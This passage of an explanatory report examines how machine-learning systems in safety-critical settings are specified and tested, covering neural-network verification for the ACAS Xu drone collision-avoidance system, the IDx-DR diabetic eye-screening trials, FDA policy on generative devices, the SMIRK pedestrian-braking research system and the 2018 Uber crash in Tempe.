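- Its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (177.6°), so it is flying almost exactly the opposite way.
- The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

"Clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score for any input in this region. Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input in the region that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score.

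The network can be written as a list of equations. Each hidden node adds up weighted values from the layer before and passes on the sum if it is positive, or 0 if it is negative. This function is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Everything else in the network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and limits, either finds values that satisfy them all or shows that none exist. But each ReLU can be on or off, so the 300 in one network have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

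Reluplex puts off choosing whether each node is on or off. It uses one variable for the sum that enters a node and another for the value that leaves it, and at first allows the two to be inconsistent. It adjusts variables that lie outside their limits, then repairs nodes whose two variables are inconsistent, which may push other variables outside their limits again. After five repairs to the same node, it splits the problem into one version with the node on and one with it off.

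It also uses the limits on the inputs to work out limits on the values deeper in the network. If the sum entering a node must lie between 1 and 4, for example, that node is always on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the nodes settled the rest. If the search finds values that satisfy every equation, those values are a counterexample. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the statement holds for every point in the region.

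The head-on statement held for all 42 networks tested, because every branch ended in a contradiction. The researchers left out three networks, which covered cases where the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would stay vertically separated for at least another 60 seconds. The 42 proofs took just under eight hours of computing in total.

The proof covers infinitely many inputs, but the region makes up only about one forty-millionth of each network's input range. Two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, so if they are at the same height, a turn that begins in this region comes too late. The statement also doesn't specify which way the drone should turn. The proof is a sensible check that the networks are consistent, but it is far from showing that they prevent collisions.

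Katz and colleagues tested ten statements, with mixed results. They could not settle whether one network ever commands a strong turn when vertical separation is large, because the program ran out of time checking the network's entire input range. They refuted the statement that, after a "weak left" advisory with large vertical separation, a network either repeats the advice or returns "clear of conflict". In the counterexample, the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had also shown this fault, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

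A third result showed that the statement being checked can itself be wrong. The statement required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. Reluplex refuted it on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may advise another turn even if the intruder is distant.

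The program used rounded arithmetic for speed, with checks to keep the errors small, so its proofs are not strictly guaranteed. Verifying networks of this type is also NP-complete, so every known method can take a very long time in the worst case.

### Collisions in the full loop

Even a perfect set of such proofs covers only one output at a time. In flight, the networks issue an advisory every second, the drone turns, and its new position becomes part of the next input. Bak and Tran set out to prove that this loop never leads to a collision. To make the task easier, they assumed that the sensors are perfect, the drone follows each advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same height.

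They added a step that rounds positions, speeds and headings before the networks receive them. A rounded system has a finite number of inputs, so a computer can simply run the networks on each one, whatever their size or structure. Instead of following every possible encounter forwards, Bak and Tran started from the collisions. They divided all possible collision states into 1,267,200 groups and treated each group as follows:

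1. Calculate where the two aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the command that the drone was following.
2. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier positions, and keep only the ones where they would have issued that command.
3. Repeat from the positions that remain.

If a chain reaches back to a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the rounded system allows a collision between aircraft that started outside its range. The rounded system is safe if every chain ends before reaching such a point. Rounding might create a collision that the real networks would avoid, so Bak and Tran replayed each collision on the original system.

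The search usually took less than a minute to find collisions that also happened without rounding. In one collision, the drone flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but 56 seconds later the aircraft are only 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range, or an extra advisory that forbids turning. In another collision, a fast intruder approaches from behind and the drone is already moving clear of its path. The networks cause the collision by turning the drone back into the path.

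A slower encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the direction of the intruder passes from −180° to 180°. Both values mean directly behind the drone, but the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other. At that moment the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran think the jump is the likely cause. To avoid such jumps in a similar system, Christensen and colleagues propose supplying the sine and cosine of each angle, which change continuously.

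Most of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran narrowed the operating conditions. With the drone's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes, checking once for each second of flight. At speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles an hour, faster than an airliner cruises, so few operators could use a system with that minimum.

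For comparison, the researchers also simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same height, each batch averaged about 17 collisions. When the height difference was changing, the average fell to 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. In the same-height simulations, no collision involved a drone flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with a drone flying at 882 feet per second.

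These random encounters covered the whole stated range evenly, unlike real traffic, in which a slow drone rarely meets an aircraft flying close to the speed of sound. Developers usually judge collision avoidance by how much it reduces total risk, and a system can do well on that measure even if it occasionally causes a collision. The networks were also an early prototype. Still, the collisions occurred within the range the designers had stated for the system, which included these speeds.

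Compression may not have caused all of these failures. When the networks turned the drone at the first opportunity, a table with the same range limit could hardly have done better. The problem was the distance at which the designers had decided the system should start to work. Drawing the boundary around the networks alone leaves such decisions unexamined, because each advisory can look reasonable on its own. Once Bak and Tran included the motion of both aircraft, they could trace collisions to the limit on distance, the missing "do not turn" advisory and the way the angle was represented as a number.

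### Checking every grid point

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, returned to the narrower question of whether a network reproduces its table. They studied the Safety Net, a design that other researchers had introduced in 2021. In this design, the developers train a network on the whole table, run it on every grid point, and store each point it gets wrong in a small table of corrections. In flight, the system checks the corrections table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

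The developers hold out no data for testing, because the network only has to memorise the table. Even a network that reproduces the table poorly can be part of a correct system, but the system then needs more memory to store the extra corrections.

The researchers built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems by Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who had also worked on Reluplex. HCAS advises turns, like ACAS Xu, and VCAS advises climbs and descents, like ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for aircraft that now carry TCAS. Sizes are in MiB, which are slightly larger than megabytes.

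| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Possible advisories | 5 | 9 |
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points that the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The remaining errors are at roughly 7,500 grid points for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS. With the corrections, both systems match the original table at every grid point. Each answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer, and the system needs only one per second.

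Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4,096 MiB that a table for ACAS X would need. This comparison overstates the memory saving, because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller systems than ACAS X. Their Safety Nets return only an advisory, so a plain list with one byte per grid point would do the same job. The list would take up about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than the corresponding Safety Net. The researchers estimate that a more compact format for the corrections would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, less than the one-byte list. Overall, these examples are better evidence of correctness at the grid points than of a memory saving.

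Compression matters more for the full ACAS Xu system than for HCAS, which fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second and so excludes the large differences in speed behind most of Bak and Tran's collisions. The official standard for ACAS Xu requires the system to handle speeds from 0 to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similar grid for the full system would have about 1.2 billion points in each part, compared with 53,792 for HCAS. If the networks still got 0.35% of them wrong, each part would need about 4 million corrections. The error rate could well be higher because the full table is more complicated.

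The guarantee also applies only at the grid points. Between them, the system rounds the situation to the nearest point. The HCAS grid has consecutive distances of 40,000 and 48,000 feet, so the system treats an intruder at 43,000 feet as if it were at 40,000. The grid's angles are 9° apart. The original tables instead blend the scores of neighbouring points. The Safety Net from 2021 had proofs for the continuous regions between grid lines, as Reluplex does, but only for aircraft at the same height and at one fixed pair of speeds.

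If following its table leads to a collision, a Safety Net that matches the table perfectly will also lead to that collision. Julian and Kochenderfer did prove that the loop of networks and aircraft is safe for a version of HCAS, again with both speeds fixed. Bak and Tran's attempt on ACAS Xu failed at the step of extending such a proof to the full range of speeds.

### European guidance and the unfinished standard

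The 2024 issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist or work with people. It requires developers to describe how the aircraft will use the system and to define an operational design domain for the learned part. For HCAS, Christensen and colleagues use the ranges of the input numbers as that domain. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) define a more detailed domain for collision avoidance, with conditions such as the weather and the pilot's reaction time. They developed their method because EASA requires these definitions but gives little guidance on how to write them.

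EASA also asks developers to verify the trained model against its requirements and show that it behaves stably across the whole domain, including edge cases. Another objective is a numerical bound on generalisation, meaning how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on its training data. The agency acknowledges that bounds from statistical theory are often too loose to be useful for large networks.

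Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets this objective by construction, since its error is zero at every grid point. This is much stronger than any statistical bound, provided the regulator accepts the grid as a description of the domain. Real distances and headings vary continuously, so developers would still have to justify rounding them to the grid.

EASA is still developing the rules. In June 2026, it released a proposed third issue of the concept paper (EASA, 2026), with comments open until August 12. The draft adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. In November 2025, the agency had proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act. These specifications are general, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation. *EASA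 Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving towards such requirements.

Industry is writing a companion standard, ARP6983/ED-324, through SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. It covers how to develop aircraft systems that use machine learning and how to show that they are safe. The two bodies formed their joint committee in 2019. In mid-2025 EUROCAE aimed to publish the standard by the end of that year, but by August SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. Supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

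## Eye screening for diabetes: one disease, one camera, one kind of patient

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors treat this disease, diabetic retinopathy, most successfully when they find it early. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), which looks for the disease in photographs that ordinary clinic staff can take. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

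IDx-DR's inputs are photographs of a million or more pixels each, and unlike ACAS Xu, it has no table of right answers. Its designers instead narrowed the task by limiting it to one disease, one camera and one kind of patient.

### The authorisation as a specification

The FDA's decision summary, available in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, covers all four parts of a specification.

| Part | What the FDA's summary states |
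|---|---|
| Inputs | Four sharp colour photographs from a Topcon NW400 camera, at least 1,000 × 1,000 pixels each. Each eye needs one centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one centred on the macula, the area of sharpest vision |
| Outputs | "More than mild" retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality |
| Boundary | Software on the clinic's computer and on the company's servers, for use with the named camera by trained operators |
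| Function | Helping health care providers find more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |

"More than mild" means level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or swelling of the macula, in at least one eye. The first two outputs come with advice to refer patients with a positive result to an eye specialist and rescreen those with a negative result in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

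The summary also lists inputs that clinics must not submit, such as scanned prints, black-and-white images and pictures of anything other than a retina. Its instructions for abstentions are to immediately retest or refer any patient who gets no result. If there is still no result after eye drops have widened the pupils, the patient may have a cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy and should see a specialist.

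FDA rules for this type of software require a protocol for deciding which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. D'Amour and colleagues' results on an unfamiliar retinal camera suggest that a new camera can be such a change. In June 2023, the FDA (2023) cleared a new version of EyeArt, a competing system, for use with the Topcon NW400 as well as two Canon models. The developer, Eyenuk, had also updated the software's image-quality check. It supported the new version with a clinical study that enrolled 246 people and compared the Topcon with a Canon camera.

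### A separate check on the photographs

IDx-DR first runs an algorithm that checks whether the four photographs are good enough. Independent detectors test whether the right area of the retina is visible and whether focus, colour balance and exposure are adequate. The operator gets the result within seconds, and if the photographs fail, the software shows whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. A second algorithm looks for disease only if the photographs pass.

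Unlike the digit reader's confidence threshold, this check is separate from the diagnosis, so it can reject a blurred image even if the second algorithm would have given a confident answer. But it does not cover the patient's age or medical history, so a sharp photograph from a child, or from someone already diagnosed with retinopathy, could pass. The clinic's staff have to enforce those limits.

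The diagnostic algorithm has separate detectors for the signs that doctors look for, including tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their results into a diagnosis. Engineers can therefore test both whether the system finds bleeding and whether it reaches the right diagnosis. This structure should also make the system less likely to rely on irrelevant features, as the ship classifier relied on waves. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that the structure reduces the risk of racial bias, because the signs of retinopathy are the same in every ethnic group.

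### What the trial measured

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in 2017. The developer, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. If the software rejected a set of photographs, the operators could retake them twice, then give eye drops and try up to three more times.

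Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes and scanned the maculas. Three expert readers graded the photographs by majority vote. Of the 892 participants who completed all procedures, 819 had both an expert grade and a diagnosis from IDx-DR.

| | Experts: more than mild | Experts: none or mild |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR: detected | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR: not detected | 25 | 556 |
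| Total | 198 | 621 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test detects. The system detected 173 of 198, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate its sensitivity at 87.2%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who get a negative result. In the trial, 556 of 621 did, or 89.5%. Partway through the trial, the researchers recruited people with high blood sugar to find enough cases. Correcting for this raised specificity to 90.7%.

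Both figures exceeded the trial's goals of 85% and 82.5%. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% goal. The statistical test only required the researchers to rule out a sensitivity below 75%.

Most of the missed cases were less urgent. IDx-DR detected everyone at level 43 or above on the severity scale, and 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight. The FDA also reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening could catch a missed case.

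How often a positive result is correct depends on how common the disease is among the patients screened. In the trial, 73% of the people with a positive result had the disease. At a clinic where only 10% of patients had it, about 51% of positive results would be correct, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. Nearly half of the referrals would be unnecessary, even though the software and its specification were unchanged.

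An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons for the drop:

- The experts in the trial saw more than twice as much of the retina as IDx-DR did, and stereoscopic images let them see swelling that flat photographs may not show. In the laboratory, the experts had graded the same flat photographs as the software.
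- Experienced photographers took the experts' pictures, while newly trained clinic staff took the ones for IDx-DR.
- The trial recruited patients as they came, which reduced the bias that can enter when researchers select images for a laboratory dataset.

The first reason is that the specified input, four photographs, leaves out part of the retina, so no algorithm can find a lesion that lies entirely outside them. A test that compares the software only with experts who read the same four photographs will not reveal this limit.

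### The missing results

Of the 73 people without a full result, 40 had no complete expert grade and 33 had photographs that IDx-DR rejected. IDx-DR therefore gave a diagnosis to 96.1% of the 852 people with a complete expert grade, a figure the researchers call "imageability".

For the 40 missing expert grades, the researchers calculated a worst case by assuming that every one would have contradicted the software. Sensitivity then fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%. (The FDA's summary gives the same percentages but describes a slightly different assumption, about 35 participants.)

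This worst case leaves out the 33 people for whom IDx-DR abstained, 10 of whom had more than mild retinopathy. If we count those 10 as missed, IDx-DR found 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. If the clinics refer all 33 to a specialist, the whole procedure finds 183 of 208, or 88%, but also refers another 23 people without the disease. The effect of abstention on patients depends on what the clinic does next, which the software does not control.

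Abstentions may also affect some groups more than others. Of the 73 people without a full result, 48% had clouded lenses, compared with 10% of the rest. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the rest. The trial report describes the racial difference as not significant, but a simple comparison of those two shares suggests it was more than chance. The 73 include people whose expert grades were missing, so these figures don't show how the software's own abstentions were distributed.

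### A German hospital outside the US limits

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg between 2020 and 2021. The US limits did not apply there because the software has separate European approval. The version tested returned one of four grades (none, mild, moderate or severe) instead of a positive or negative result.

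| | US trial | German study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults without symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Inpatients aged 8 to 92, including people with known eye disease |
| Camera | Topcon NW400 | Topcon NW400 or Zeiss VISUCAM 500 |
| Eye drops | After three failed attempts | None |
| Retakes after the software rejected a set | Up to five | None |
| Patients who received a diagnosis | 96.1% of those with an expert grade | 63.4% |

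Of the 875 patients, 555 received a grade. The software rejected the photographs of 228 (26.1%), and the examiners could not get a complete set of images from the other 92 (10.5%).

The lack of drops and retakes could explain much of the gap between the two studies. In the US trial, only 64.7% of participants completed the photographs at the first attempt, close to the German 63.4%, and 23.6% needed drops. The similarity may be partly coincidence, because the patients were so different. Hunfeld and colleagues avoided drops because they can in rare cases cause a dangerous rise in eye pressure, and a screening site may have no ophthalmologist to treat it. They ruled out retakes partly to imitate a busy clinic.

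Small pupils were a major cause of missing grades. The researchers measured pupils in a subgroup of 141 patients, and IDx-DR could grade only 32% of those with pupils under 3 millimetres. Older patients and those with cataracts or poor eyesight were also less likely to receive a grade. The examiners failed to get complete images from 40% of the 47 patients they photographed with the Zeiss camera. These causes overlap, since pupils shrink and lenses cloud with age, and the researchers did not separate their effects.

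The results also depended on who took the photographs. One nurse failed to get complete images from 15.8% of patients, another from 3.3%, and a medical student from none. On the student's first day, the software rejected 46.9% of the image sets. By the fourth day it rejected none, but after a break of 196 days it rejected 18.8%. The FDA's insistence on operator training seems justified, although the US trial gave its operators only one session.

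Missing images were also more common among some of the patients who most needed treatment. The examiners could not get a complete set from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. A clinic that treated a missing result as reassuring would overlook some of its sickest patients. The US instructions account for this problem.

### Overgrading without a warning

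To check the grades, ophthalmologists examined the patients' eyes after widening the pupils. Among patients graded by IDx-DR, the software's grade matched the ophthalmologist's in 54.2% of cases, was more severe in 41.0% and was milder in 4.8%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.28.

Ophthalmologists also graded the photographs without seeing the software's results. Compared with those readings, IDx-DR overgraded 43.6% of patients, so the overgrading cannot be due only to details that an eye examination shows and a photograph does not. But in 88.5% of the undergraded cases, the ophthalmologist reading the photographs also gave a milder grade than the one from the eye examination. This supports Abràmoff and colleagues' view that some disease lies outside the four photographs.

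The 41.0% figure exaggerates the problem for the US version, which puts "none" and "mild" in the same category. IDx-DR graded about 222 patients too severely, but it graded only 152 as moderate or severe. It therefore graded at least 70 patients as "mild" instead of "none", which would not lead to a referral in the United States. Doctors also often disagree about mild and moderate disease, and only one ophthalmologist examined each patient, whereas the US trial used three readers.

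Stating and checking the limits on the photographs helped. Most of the difficulties with small pupils, cataracts and inexperienced operators led to a missing grade, which staff could see and act on. The overgraded patients' photographs, however, passed the quality check, and nothing in the output distinguished these patients from those with correct grades. Hunfeld and colleagues changed the patients, the procedure and the standard of comparison at once, so their results cannot show how much of the overgrading came from going beyond the conditions of the US trial.

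Visible failures can still add to ophthalmologists' work. If the hospital had referred all 320 patients without a grade, along with the 152 whom IDx-DR graded as moderate or severe, 54% of its patients would have needed to see an ophthalmologist. The same calculation for the US trial gives 32%. An ophthalmologist visits the Karlsburg hospital only once a week. Hunfeld and colleagues think the software could help decide whom to see first, but conclude that its use for screening still needs close supervision.

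### Diseases outside the function

IDx-DR is designed to detect one disease, but a photograph of the retina can show signs of others. In the US trial, the experts saw an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 of the 819 participants. IDx-DR gave 6 of them a negative result. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about a third of people with this sign have some form of glaucoma, or about 2 of those 6. Another 26 participants had deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration, and 13 of them got a negative result.

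These results are not failures, since IDx-DR does not screen for either disease and its warnings exclude other diseases, including glaucoma by name. They could still be a hazard in Khlaaf's sense, because a patient who hears "negative" and "rescreen in 12 months" may skip an eye examination that would have found glaucoma. But many people with diabetes don't have regular examinations, and for them the alternative may be no check at all. The trial was not designed to measure this risk, and its numbers are too small for a reliable estimate.

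### US policy on generative devices

The FDA relies on a device's stated function, or intended use, to decide whether to regulate it, which risk class it belongs to and what evidence the developer must provide. That use is harder to limit for generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content.

The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisers, describes an app that takes a herb and a drug and lists the interactions that researchers have reported. The agency generally does not enforce its device requirements on such apps because the risk is low. A generative version with the same stated function might recommend a different combination, which is treatment advice, or invent an interaction. Its outputs could therefore go beyond that function even if the user asked only the intended question.

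At the same advisory meeting in November 2024, FDA scientists Garcia and Badano listed "open-ended inputs and outputs" as a reason a product's intended use is hard to define (*Regulatory Science Challenges for Generative AI Applications in Medical Devices*, 2024). They compared three ways to evaluate generative AI devices. Standard test sets allow large comparisons but cover few tasks, and developers may train their models to do well on them. Expert reviewers can judge new tasks, but they are expensive and often disagree. A second AI model can grade many more outputs, but someone has to validate that model too.

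A second advisory meeting, in November 2025, covered generative AI devices for mental health, such as chatbots that offer therapy. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) reported that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, none for mental health.

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the paper's warning that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices, which may have too many possible inputs and outputs for representative testing. The paper considers assessing a device's competence somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation. Developers would have to test the finished product, not only the model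 inside it. The paper also proposes rating risk by how much the device does on its own and how serious the consequences could be.

Clinical confirmation would be most useful if it involved the kinds of patients and questions the device will be used for. According to MedTech Dive, a trade publication, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

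None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on October 19, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency had received hundreds of comments.

In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative ones. Some generative products can still reach patients through a pilot programme called TEMPO, which lets companies release products without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

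## Automated driving: operating conditions written in words

Developers of an automated car cannot list every scene it will encounter, so they specify its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it should be able to drive. Under SAE J3016, the standard that also defines six levels of driving automation, an ODD can include limits on place, time of day and weather, and can require the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic.

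A widely used taxonomy, written in 2018 for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, sorts the conditions into six groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | Road types, surfaces, edges and curves |
| Operational constraints | Speed limits, traffic conditions |
| Objects | Signs, other road users, obstacles |
| Connectivity | Links to other vehicles or to a remote control centre |
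| Environmental conditions | Weather, light |
| Zones | Regions, school areas, construction sites |

A British standard from 2020, PAS 1883, covers similar ground under three headings: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic.

These lists are short, but their combinations multiply quickly. Suppose a developer distinguishes 6 road types, 5 speed ranges, 5 kinds of weather, 4 levels of light, 4 road surfaces and 4 levels of traffic. The number of combinations is

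6 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 9,600

Four more attributes with four values each would raise the number of combinations to about 2.5 million. A tester who spent one minute on each would need almost five years without a break. Each combination also contains countless scenes, because "city street, 30 miles an hour, rain, dusk, wet surface, light traffic" does not specify who is on the street or what they will do next.

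Testers often settle for covering every pair of values at least once. The example has 325 such pairs, and a few dozen tests can cover them all. These tests will catch a fault that appears whenever it rains at dusk, but they can miss one that also requires heavy traffic.

### From written conditions to test images

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, followed one set of written conditions all the way to test results. SMIRK is a research system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, while a human does the rest of the driving. The researchers deliberately made its domain very small:

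- The road is a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings and a gravel shoulder, in open green countryside.
- The car drives at no more than 70 km/h, and there is no other traffic.
- There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.
- It is a clear day with the sun overhead, and the sensors are clean.

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. A second network checks whether the object resembles the training data, and simple rules reject absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes with full force.

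SMIRK's main safety requirement is to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else, which the researchers call ghost braking, and either failure could kill someone. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK has missed, but has no chance to counteract ghost braking. The researchers therefore let the pedestrian detector miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but make at most one false detection within 80 metres per 1,000 images.

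They then turned the domain into requirements for the data. For example, each image could contain at most one pedestrian, and the images together had to cover distances from 10 to 100 metres, every viewing angle, and speeds from 0 to 15 km/h. To meet these requirements, they wrote scripts that sent eight simulated people through 616 scenarios each. In 560 of these, the person crossed the road, from either side, at 4 speeds, 7 angles and 10 distances from the car. In the other 56, the person walked or ran along the road. Another 100 scenarios used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders to represent things other than pedestrians.

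The requirements and the scripts are both public, and they do not quite match. The lowest pedestrian speed in the scripts was 1 metre per second, so no scenario had a pedestrian who stood still throughout. SMIRK did brake correctly for stationary pedestrians in three later tests.

The pedestrian detector trained on three of the eight people: two men and a woman in ordinary clothes. Engineers who had not developed it ran the final test on three others: a woman in business dress, a boy and a male road worker. They reported results for the whole test and for slices of it, such as running pedestrians, women, children and people partly outside the picture. The detector found 97.9% of all pedestrians but only 84% of those partly outside the picture.

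### A monitor that rejected a road worker

SMIRK's monitor for unfamiliar images is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to reconstruct it. The researchers trained it on the same data as the detector, so it should reconstruct familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK therefore rejects any object with a large reconstruction error.

| Final test | Requirement | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
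|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

Without the monitor, the detector made too many false detections. About half were pyramids, and the rest were children the network had drawn an inaccurate box around. With the monitor, the detector met every requirement but missed about 18 times as many nearby pedestrians.

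In an earlier test, with a woman and a man in ordinary clothes, the monitor raised the number of missed images within 80 metres only from 173 to 193. In the final test, it added 2,762 missed images across all distances, and 2,546 of them (92%) showed the road worker. The monitor had been trained on people in ordinary clothes and apparently classified the worker as unfamiliar. But the researchers had listed male road workers among the people to expect in the domain, so the worker was an intended input.

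A single rejection can matter because SMIRK keeps ignoring an object after rejecting it once. Still, the car braked at the first opportunity in all four full-system scenarios with the road worker.

The monitor also does little to check the written conditions. An early version examined the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not tell the simple shapes from pedestrians. The researchers therefore switched to a version that examines only the area around the detected object.

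### What 25 simulated scenarios covered

To test the whole system, Borg and colleagues varied the pedestrian's starting side, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed, which gives 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 2,430 combinations. They used a program to choose 25 scenarios. That is too few to cover every pair of values, although they report that it does, because the six appearances and five directions alone make 30 pairs and each scenario covers only one of them. The published list includes 21 of the 30. For example, it has no scenario in which the child moves straight towards the car.

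SMIRK braked as soon as it could in all 25 scenarios, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of them, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and had barely slowed at impact. Both counted as passes because the test only required SMIRK to start braking. In 13 further scenarios with simple shapes, the car never braked.

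Simulated data limit what these results can show about real roads. The scenes hardly varied apart from moving clouds, and they contained only what a script put there. The detector's training examples of things other than pedestrians were therefore only scenery and cylinders, whereas a real country road has deer, signposts and hay bales. The simulated radar also gave all pedestrians one signature and all shapes a simpler one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic radar might have changed the results, and they warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their work is most useful for showing how much documentation and testing even a tiny domain requires.

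### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records.

Uber had limited its tests in the area to mapped routes, non-highway roads, speeds of up to 45 miles an hour, and weather without heavy rain or snow. It allowed tests in any light. The software would not start outside a mapped route, but the human operator had to enforce limits such as those on weather. The crash happened within all these limits. The road was dry and had street lighting, the car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

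The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the left lane and stationary |
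| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and it treated anything in the class "other" as stationary. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Herzberg was crossing the road throughout, but the software never predicted that path.

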